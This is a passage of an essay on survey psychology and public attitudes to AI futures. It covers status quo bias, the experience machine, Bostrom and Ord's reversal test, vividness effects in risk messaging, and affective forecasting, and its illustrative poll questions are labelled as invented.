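These decisions were hypothetical, but people can have just as strong a preference for a situation they have lived with. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Offered six combinations of reliability and price, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's. Perhaps the customers with frequent power cuts had adapted to them, in which case keeping the cheaper supply was sensible. Bostrom and Ord call such a preference status quo bias only when it is irrational, so detecting the preference in a survey is not enough to establish bias.

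### The experience machine in reverse

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He used the example against hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. If hedonism were true, the machine would offer a better life, so widespread refusal suggests that people also value contact with reality.

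People might also refuse to plug in because doing so would mean leaving the life they have. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing the question, and in 2010 Felipe De Brigard tried this on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. He asked them to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now unplug or stay. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that he used three versions, which differed in what students learned about their real lives. Each version had 24 students, according to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

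| Real life outside the machine | Chose real life | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 54% | 46% |
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The prison version shows little, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The result of the Monaco version is more surprising, since half the students turned down a life that was real and luxurious.

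De Brigard did not put Nozick's original question to the same students. The nearest comparison is from *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), where 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality in the original scenario. That is 30 percentage points more than in De Brigard's version without details. The gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the students and the wording also differed.

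When life outside the machine was not plainly worse, De Brigard's students split about evenly between staying and leaving. If only the starting point mattered, most would have stayed. Reversing the question seems to have removed most of the majority for reality without creating one for the machine. Weijers also mentions a version that emphasised the status quo, in which 59% stayed, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance.

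Some reasons for staying are not biases. An unknown life is a gamble, and in a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) names risk aversion as another possible influence on people's answers. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that unplugging would also cut people off from their existing relationships. Staying for the sake of friends is different from preferring the status quo simply because it is the status quo.

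### A stranger, a pill and absent friends

Weijers wrote a scenario to remove the advantage of the present state altogether. In it, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently. About 55% of 77 students thought the machine would be best for him, whereas only 16% had chosen Nozick's machine for themselves.

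The starting point probably accounts for less than half of this increase. The Boris scenario also involved choosing for somebody else, a promise of much more enjoyable experiences and an instruction to assume that the machine worked perfectly. In a 2011 version of the experiment, Weijers compared two strangers, one living in reality and one with the divided past. Of the 93 students asked about the first stranger, 48% chose the machine, compared with 60% of the 124 asked about the second. This comparison comes closest to isolating the starting point, and its 12-point gap is slightly less than two standard errors.

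Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people may value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure. He rewrote the scenario so that its character, Boris, would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the lack of an "equally good" option a serious mistake. A forced choice does count faint preferences the same as strong ones. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 indicated that the choice made no difference. The two results are compatible if many people care about reality up to a point, and how many of them choose the machine depends on how much extra pleasure it offers.

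Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill in 2018. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. Swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank, but the pill also leaves people in the real world and changes only how they feel. The experiment therefore can't show whether more people accepted the pill because it was familiar or because they would stay in the real world.

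Weijers ran two surveys with American workers on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 42% of 140 people thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place in an experience machine. In the second, people also read that all their family and friends had accepted places in other machines, and 68% of 101 people said they would accept. The 26-point gap is about four standard errors. Much of people's apparent preference for reality may be attachment to their family and friends, although these were separate surveys and not random halves of one sample.

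### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord try to expose status quo bias by argument. Their example is a safe method for raising human intelligence, which some people oppose because it might produce boredom, deadlier weapons or more inequality. They ask these critics whether it would then be good to *lower* intelligence. Hardly anyone would say yes, but a person who rejects both changes must believe the present level happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it.

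Such a coincidence is unlikely. Let V(x) be the value of society's condition when some quantity, such as average intelligence, is at level x. For a small change d,

V(x + d) ≈ V(x) + V′(x) × d

where V′(x) is the slope of the value curve at the present level. If the slope is positive, a small increase makes things better, and if it is negative, a small decrease does. Both changes can make things worse only at a peak, where the slope is zero, and most points on a curve are not peaks. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who rejects both directions owes an explanation. If they have none, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

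Often there is an explanation for preferring the status quo. Evolution has probably kept the ratio of heart size to body size near its best value. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, vehicles and buildings would no longer fit. A critic of a change can also pass the test by welcoming the opposite change. Bostrom and Ord cite the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now.

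The majorities who said in 2026 that AI was moving too fast are in Sandel's position. They reject a faster pace but would welcome a slower one, so the reversal test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias. The minority who called the pace about right would need to explain why a change in either direction would be worse, though some of them may only have been choosing a safe middle answer.

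Status quo bias could work in both directions in these polls. It could favor keeping the current pace, which continues the existing trend, or slowing down, which preserves today's world for longer. Only a minority chose the current pace in the Quinnipiac and CBS News polls, so attachment to the trend cannot have been overwhelming, and attachment to today's world may have been stronger.

The test is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. A wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum, so someone can consistently reject both a vast increase and a vast decrease. This weakness applies to superintelligence, which few people would consider a small change. Clarke (2016) also argues, in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in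 a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they claim.

### Poison in the water

Some critics would answer that a change could be good in itself but too costly or risky to make. Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test, which adds a two-stage story, to address this objection.

1. A chemical enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. It seems right to use it.
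2. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The therapy still works, so people will become more intelligent than they ever were. Somebody proposes adding poison to the water to keep intelligence where it is.

The proposal in the second stage seems absurd. But refusing it leaves people where they would have been if they had used the therapy with no poison in the water. Bostrom and Ord infer that the case for using the therapy today is strong.

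The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the current level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. In the first stage, people must act to preserve the current level, while in the second they would have to act to stop it from rising. Someone who refuses to add the poison has already considered the costs and risks of a more intelligent population, so these can no longer be the reason for rejecting the therapy.

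Bostrom and Ord limit the argument to consequences. A person who thinks it is worse to cause a change than to allow one can still treat the two cases differently.

### A benevolent superintelligence from both sides

The same reversal can be applied to an AI future, such as a society run by a benevolent superintelligence. This society is like Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, but without his assurance that most people approve. A pollster could split a sample randomly in half and ask each half one of the following questions. The wording and the results discussed below are invented for illustration.

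| Starting point | Question |
|---|---|
| Human government | People govern your country as they do today. A superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare could take over for good. It would end poverty and most diseases, but nobody could vote it out. Should it take over? |
| AI government | A superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare has governed your country for longer than anyone can remember. It has ended poverty and most diseases, but nobody can vote it out. People could take over for good and govern as they did in 2026, with as much poverty and disease as there was then. Should they take over? |

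Suppose that 75% prefer human government in the first version and 45% in the second. If nobody wants change for its own sake, the sample consists of three groups:

- 45% want human government from either starting point.
- 25% want AI government from either starting point.
- 30% want to keep whichever government they have.

A pollster who asked only the first question would report that three-quarters of the public want humans in charge, while one who asked only the second would report that the same public favours the AI by 55% to 45%.

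The double reversal test is harder to apply here. Suppose an illness impairs the judgement of everyone in public office, and the country hands some of their decisions to a reliable AI so that government works as well as before. When the officials recover, government will work better than ever if the AI keeps its role. Taking the decisions back would give up that improvement, but it would not be absurd as poisoning the water is. The gene therapy changed only how intelligent people were, whereas the AI changed both how well government works and who governs, so someone can welcome the better government and still object to the AI's role in it.

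### Good reasons to stay put

Even a gap of 30 points would not prove that 30% of people are irrational. Any change of government has transition costs, whichever way it goes. If a change brings a yearly benefit *b* for *T* years at a one-off cost *C*, it is worth making when

b × T > C

Bostrom and Ord argue that the transition costs of enhancing intelligence would be small compared with a permanent gain, but that depends on whose gain counts. Suppose the transition costs of replacing a government equal 40 years of benefits. A person who counts only their own remaining 30 years would keep whichever government they started with, while someone thinking of their descendants might accept the change, without either of them misjudging the costs.

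Risk can also be a reason to prefer the status quo. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpectedly good results, so it supports the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. But if a transfer of power were permanent, people could not correct a mistake about the AI's benevolence. The two invented questions also provide different evidence of that benevolence. In the first, people have only a promise that a new AI will be benevolent, whereas in the second the AI has already been benevolent for generations. A sensible person might trust the second AI more, just as a student might have kept the great-uncle's bonds because the great-uncle seemed to know about investing.

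People also have promises to keep and relationships to protect. Respondents have refused the experience machine because of their responsibilities to others, even though Nozick asked readers to set such duties aside. Under any system of government, people choose careers, make agreements and become loyal to institutions expecting the system to last. These commitments give them a reason to keep it that a newcomer would not have.

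The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He argued that existing valuable things merit keeping for their own sake, even when people could replace them with something somewhat better. In his view, someone who would let a fine old building be demolished whenever a slightly finer one could replace it doesn't value the building itself, only the amount of value it holds. He accepted that other reasons can outweigh this one, and he did not extend it to injustice. His argument might support keeping parliaments, crafts or traditions that an AI government would make pointless, but not poverty or disease.

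Cohen's argument directly challenges the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord compare how good society would be at different levels of some quantity, and they suspect bias when a person rejects both an increase and a decrease without showing that the present level is best. A follower of Cohen can admit that the present is not best and still want to keep what is valuable in it. The drawback of this position is that it depends on history. People born under the AI government would have the same kind of reason to preserve what is valuable in their own society.

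### Telling the reasons apart

Tegmark's poll, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey and the national polls on speed all started from the present world, so they cannot show how much of the public's caution depends on that starting point, let alone how much of it is a mistake. A survey could begin to find out by asking the two questions above and giving some randomly chosen respondents further facts.

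| Possible reason for keeping the present system | Fact to add to both questions |
|---|---|
| Transition costs | The change would be gradual and peaceful, and nobody would lose money or work because of it |
| Risk | A similar country has lived under the other system for just as long, with the results described |
| Promises and attachments | The change would begin only when everyone now alive has died |
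| Existing valuable things | The country's institutions, traditions and works of art would survive and keep their roles |

If adding a fact narrows the gap between the two starting points, the reason that fact addresses probably explains part of the gap. Suppose the gap is 30 points among people who read no added fact and 18 points among those who read that the change would be costless. Transition costs would then account for about 12 points. The gap that remains among people who read all four facts is the best candidate for bias in Bostrom and Ord's sense.

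The separation would be imperfect, because a change that begins after everyone now alive has died removes most personal transition costs as well as personal attachments. A third version of the question could help by asking what settlers should choose for a new country that has no government yet. Like Samuelson and Zeckhauser's neutral question, it would show which system people prefer when neither is already in place.

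Such a survey would need more than 3,100 respondents to test a single reason. If opinion is evenly divided, a pollster needs about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two starting points. Detecting whether an added fact narrows that gap by 10 points takes about 780 people in each of four groups, because chance affects all four percentages.

Respondents also have to accept the added facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's test gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would break down. A 2018 study by Guido Löhr found such failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. Many people would surely doubt that a superintelligence was benevolent, even if a pollster insisted that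 it was. Asking them to explain their choice, as Weijers and Rowland did, would at least show how many had not accepted the scenario as described.

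## Vivid descriptions of the far future

Surveys usually describe a distant future in a sentence or two. The invented question about an AI government, for example, included little more than the fact that the AI had ended poverty and most diseases. A longer text could describe an ordinary day there. The added vividness (how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking a description is) may change people's answers. But a longer text usually adds new facts too, and those can give people good reasons to answer differently.

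### Three outcomes and two differences

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst:

- **A:** There is no catastrophe.
- **B:** A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- **C:** A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

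Most people put A first and C last. The researchers then asked these people which difference in badness was greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad", because they thought losing the last fifth of humanity was worse than losing the first four-fifths.

The answer depends on how much the future counts. Let N be the number of people alive and F the value of all later lives, measured in present lives. If survivors of the smaller catastrophe would rebuild and have the same future, then

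difference between A and B = 0.8N

difference between B and C = 0.2N + F

Compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. If N people are alive today, the first difference, between no catastrophe and 80% dying, is 0.8N lives. The second difference, between 80% and everyone dying, is 0.2N lives plus F, the number of future people who would never be born. The second is greater when F is more than 0.6N, which is 4.8 billion people if about 8 billion are alive. A few more centuries of humanity would include far more people than that. Someone who finds the first difference greater must therefore give future people much less weight than living ones, doubt that the survivors would recover, or not be thinking about the future at all. Parfit, whose original example had 99% of people dying, found the second difference greater but expected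 most people to disagree.

Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to five versions of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | What was different | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | The catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
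| Long-term consequences | A note says that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Unless humanity dies out, it has a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Every version differed significantly from the control except sterilisation in the American sample, which narrowly missed significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims, and that they notice the end of the species more when the victims are zebras or when nobody dies immediately.

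These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in another order, so the groups are no longer strictly random. That matters little here, since the figures as a share of all British participants assigned to each version are 19% for the control, 39% for long-term consequences and 67% for utopia.

The researchers also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students, and 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, compared with 77% in the utopia version. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the shares were 86% and 95%. The description of utopia made much less difference to this group, presumably because they already had the long-term future in mind.

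### Separating the picture from the facts

The note about long-term consequences contains no imagery, yet it raised the share by 27 points in the British sample and 21 in the American one, so vividness explains little of the increase. The note reminded people of something they had overlooked, although asking them to "please remember" the long term may also have hinted at the answer the researchers expected.

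The utopia version added about 27 more points in both samples. It describes a world without war, crime or depression, which is easier to picture than "a long future", but it also changes the facts of the scenario. Survivors of the smaller catastrophe are now certain to recover, whereas the note said only that they could. The future is also certain to be better than the present, which makes F larger. These changes could shift a person's answer even if the imagery had no effect.

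An earlier study by the same team suggests that these facts matter to people. The 183 Americans surveyed expected, on average, that the future would be roughly as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse (correlation 0.51). Many readers of the utopia version were therefore being told that the future would be much better than they had assumed.

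The gap between the control and utopia versions therefore doesn't count as a framing effect. The researchers had no group that read the same promises in dry language, such as "average well-being will be far higher than today", so they couldn't isolate the effect of the vivid description. The utopia version also describes a future that is better "in every conceivable way", which leaves readers as little to object to as Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, in which the subjects are content.

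### Imagined events can seem likelier

Schubert and colleagues asked how bad each outcome would be, but vivid descriptions might also change how likely people think a future is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did, he reported in 1978. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

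Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found similar effects in 1982 when people imagined being arrested or winning a contest. They also visited homeowners who were about to be offered cable television. About 20% of those who heard about its benefits later subscribed, compared with 47% of those who imagined themselves enjoying them. Imagining the service may have made it more attractive as well as making its use seem more likely, so this result can't be attributed to availability alone.

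Detail can also produce the conjunction fallacy that YouGov saw in its extinction poll, because it makes a story more convincing but less probable. For any two events,

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y, given X)

so a scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full. Yet each step may help to explain the next, and people tend to mistake a coherent story for a likely one. In the early 1980s Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who read that a Soviet invasion of Poland came first gave the combination about three times the probability that others gave to a break for any reason.

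### A long dispute about vividness

In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory experiments that compared vivid messages with plainer ones and judged the vividness effect to be "weak if existent at all". Taylor and others later found that people thought vivid messages were more persuasive, even though these messages changed attitudes no more than plain ones did.

Carroll's results are compatible with this, because his participants imagined an event and then judged its likelihood, whereas most of the reviewed experiments gave people a message and measured their attitudes. People can read a colourful text without picturing much, or picture an outcome clearly and still dislike it.

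Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. They measured the effect as

d = (average with vivid message − average with plain message) / standard deviation

and found a d of 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for what people intended to do. Without outlying results, these fell to 0.17 and 0.22. A d of 0.17 would move a typical person from the middle of the plain group to about its 57th percentile.

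Even these smaller figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving averages, which removed some of the evidence for no effect. Most of the experiments they included were about advertising or health. People may be easier to influence about an unfamiliar future than about smoking, but the meta-analysis can't show whether they are.

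The results also varied far more than chance would predict, and in some experiments vivid messages were *less* persuasive. One possible reason is that striking details distract people from the argument. Another, proposed in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986), is that the effect depends on whether the message brings favourable information to mind. This resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers. A vivid picture of life under a benevolent AI could remind one reader of cured diseases and another of lost freedom, and their reactions could cancel out in the average.

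### Letters from the year 2050

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested vivid accounts of a good and a bad future, though they were about climate change, not AI. American parents read either a factual report or a letter that an AI had written as if from someone living in 2050, who was either a stranger or their own child. Each text described one future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not.

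Compared with the report, the letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But support for climate policy changed by no more than 0.05 points, and donations did not change significantly either. Readers of the letters rated the good future 0.3 to 0.4 points less likely, the opposite of what Carroll's experiment would suggest. Perhaps a detailed account of success made them notice how much would have to go right, or they found the letters too good to be true.

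The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of vividness. The letters did not score clearly higher than the report on the researchers' own measures of vividness. The analysis also included only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, which left 659 in the report group but 480 in the group with letters from their own child. If the parents who gave up on the letters differed from those who gave up on the report, the groups were no longer comparable.

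### A talk about superintelligence

A live event can combine vivid description with argument. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and common questions to him for 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who responded both before and after the event.

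The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved to a higher range and 6 moved to a lower one. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose 6 points, from 51% to 57%. The median moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which exaggerates the change because the median can only move by a whole range.

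People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 gave a higher answer and none a lower one, and their average rose by 12 points. Of the 10 self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and 2 gave a lower one, too few to show a trend. The difference could be because newcomers were learning something or because they were easier to impress.

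The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may also have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, even though the poll was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

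The study's most serious limitation is that it had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an hour's talk on something else. An informal poll suggests the lack of a control group matters. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people estimated the risk from AI, read one of several arguments about it and then estimated the risk again. On average, the genuine arguments raised estimates by 1.3 points. A decoy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, ranked third for how compelling people found it, although it was among the worst at raising estimates.

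The same poll shows how much counterarguments can matter. In an early round that listed them under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin presented counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them.

### Headlines and stories

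*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five short news items about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

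The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which is a smaller share of the scale and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. A few headlines can therefore shift this judgement a little, but the size of the shift depends on the response format.

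Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was no longer quite significant after correction. In the third, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. All the groups in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

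The headlines differed in subject, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of vividness. Ward and colleagues came closer in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. They wrote two versions of stories about risks such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version followed an individual victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern among the 1,794 participants. The stories about individuals raised it significantly more, but only by 0.06 points on the study's scale (standard error 0.03). Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. Reading any of the stories seems to have affected concern much more than how vividly the story was told.

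Concern also depends on how close a risk is to people's lives. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising people, while jobs and children were the most effective. The paper's purpose is to improve campaigning on AI, and its themes describe different harms, so this isn't a test of vividness either. The result suggests that the scale of a catastrophe alone is not enough to move people. Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but it combined vivid comparisons with new information.

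Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues from April 2025 that follows the development of superintelligence almost month by month. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment with a much shorter scenario, in which China is about to hand its military to a rapidly self-improving AI and the respondent must decide whether to order an immediate strike. If the tentative finding in the title is correct, describing a conflict can raise expectations of cooperation, so a frightening story doesn't necessarily make the frightening outcome seem more likely.

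### How long the effects last

None of these studies of AI risk reports a follow-up survey weeks later. Research on persuasion suggests that most of the change would fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards but by only 1.9 points at a later follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single text might have an even smaller lasting effect than these back-and-forth conversations.

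Even an immediate change in one judgement may not affect related ones. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first considered a risk to a city of one million, presumably because the comparison made the stakes of extinction clearer. But the two groups had almost the same priorities when they then divided resources between preventing extinction and improving areas such as health care and education. A pollster who asked only the first question would have concluded that the comparison made people care more about extinction.

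### Distortion or understanding?

Whether pollsters should describe futures vividly or plainly probably depends on whether they are asking how likely a future is or how good it would be. Vivid text may distort people's opinions, which would be a reason to keep descriptions as plain as possible. But plain text may leave people unaware of what they are judging, in which case answers to the vivid version are better informed.

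A description of a world without war is not evidence that such a world will come about, and people are misled if it makes them think so. But a story can give readers good reason to raise their estimate of an outcome if it describes a route they had not considered, such as an AI copying itself onto other computers. Even then, they have no good reason to consider the full story more likely than the outcome in general.

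To judge how good or bad a future would be, people may need details about what they would gain or lose. If a question leaves these out, they supply their own. Coleman and colleagues found that participants were about equally split between imagining a sudden extinction and a gradual one, and that most assumed it would involve a great deal of suffering. Two people who answer a short question about "extinction" differently may therefore agree about every particular case. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, make the same point about short descriptions of future technology, which some readers may fill in from science fiction they know.

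But researchers choose which details a vivid description includes. Rahwan and colleagues warn that immersive simulations can lead participants to respond to the experimenter's own vision of the future. They also recommend studying narrower and nearer uses of AI, because participants cannot realistically imagine a technology that changes everything at once. A vivid account of life after superintelligence may give all respondents the same picture, but an inaccurate one.

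### Equally vivid good and bad futures

An experiment could separate the picture from the facts by describing each future in three ways. The examples in this table are invented.

| Text | Good future | Bad future |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | AI has made life healthier and easier. | AI has made life unhealthier and harder. |
| Plain facts | Almost no children die. Adults work one day a week. An AI runs local government. | One child in ten dies. Most adults have no work. An AI runs local government. |
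| Story | Mara, a nurse, has never seen a child die. She works on Tuesdays, and the AI that runs her town has just opened a school. | Mara, once a nurse, has no work, like most of her neighbours. One of the ten babies born on her street died. The AI that runs her town has just closed a school. |

The pollster would randomly assign each respondent to one of the six texts. Everyone would then rate how likely and how desirable *both* futures are, and say whether they want superintelligence. A pilot study should check that readers find the two stories equally vivid and learn the same facts from a story as from its plain version. For each future,

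effect of information = average answer after plain facts − average answer after summary

effect of vividness = average answer after story − average answer after plain facts

Suppose 40% of respondents want superintelligence after reading a summary of a good future, 50% after reading plain facts about it, and 53% after reading a story with the same facts. The added information would account for 10 percentage points and the vividness for 3.

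If vividness distorts judgements of likelihood, each story should make its own future seem likelier than the plain facts do, even though it adds no evidence. Using both a good and a bad future matters because a gloomy story alone could raise estimates by putting people in a gloomy mood. If the problem is that short texts leave people uninformed, the plain facts should change judgements of desirability about as much as the story does. However, people may absorb the facts only when they read them as a story. To check this, the pollster could ask respondents to describe an ordinary day in that future and see whether readers of the story mention consequences that the others miss.

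A month later, the pollster would ask the same people the same questions without showing the texts again, and test what they remember. If readers of the story still knew the facts but now answered like readers of the plain version, the story's extra effect was probably a passing emotion. If they had also forgotten the facts, the change in their answers would be weak evidence of that, because people can lose well-founded opinions too when they forget the reasons for them.

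The follow-up would make the experiment expensive. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take 1,570 people per text, or about 9,400 in total. If a third of participants did not return, the pollster would have to start with about 14,100. Detecting an effect as small as the 1.9 points that remained after the conversations with an AI would take about 10,900 people per text, even if everyone returned.

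## Predicting how an unprecedented world would feel

Someone who has read a full account of life under an AI government still has to guess how they would feel living under one. Psychologists call this kind of guess affective forecasting. They mostly study it with ordinary events such as exams, elections and break-ups, because they can compare people's predictions with how they later report feeling. Nobody can do that yet for a world with superintelligence, so the errors people make about ordinary events are the best available guide to the errors they would make about that world.

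### Strength, length and recovery

Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* reports that people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, use the term "impact bias" for the tendency to overestimate both.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) lists six possible reasons why people overestimate how long a feeling will last. They may picture the wrong event, since "going blind" can mean anything from a slow decline to a sudden accident. They may hold false theories about what makes them happy, or exaggerate a future feeling to motivate themselves. They may start from their immediate reaction and allow too little for the passage of time. They may also forget that other things will be happening in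 their lives (focalism). The sixth reason is immune neglect. After a setback, people rationalise, find excuses and revise their opinions, usually without noticing, so they don't expect to recover as fast as they do.

All six could affect answers about AI, but picturing the wrong event is probably a larger problem there than in most of the research, where people predict how they will feel about familiar events such as a bad grade.

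### Californian weather

A bias closely related to focalism affects how people judge whole ways of life. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life as a whole and with eleven aspects of it, from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student at one of the other universities who shared their values and interests.

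The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjustment for demographic differences.

| What students rated | Difference in students' own ratings | Difference Midwesterners predicted | Difference Californians predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
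| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Californians were more satisfied with their weather, as both groups expected, but no more satisfied with their lives. Schkade and Kahneman attribute the wrong prediction to a focusing illusion, in which people give too much weight to whatever they are attending to. Students thinking about another region rated climate as more important to well-being (3.28 on a five-point scale) than those thinking about their own (3.06). When the researchers accounted for predicted satisfaction with winter weather, the predicted Californian advantage in overall satisfaction nearly disappeared.

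The mistake is easy to express in numbers. If one aspect of life differs between two places, then roughly

difference in overall satisfaction = weight of that aspect × difference in that aspect

As an invented example, suppose people living under an AI government would be 4 points less satisfied with how their country is run, and that satisfaction with government makes up 10% of their overall life satisfaction. Their life satisfaction would then be 0.4 points lower. Someone imagining that world while focusing on the AI might give government a weight of 40% and predict a drop of 1.6 points. Almost every survey question about AI futures draws attention to the AI in this way.

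Schkade and Kahneman considered a similar problem, how well people could predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations, and suspected that people would exaggerate it. Their study gives this only modest support. The students' error was about 0.6 points on an eleven-point scale, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and moving between two American campuses is a small change. Schkade and Kahneman also note that the problem is less severe when people focus on something important. Students in Ohio may seldom think about the weather, but a superintelligence could affect their work, their friendships and what they are free to do, and if it did, they would be right to give it a large weight.

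### Life after tenure

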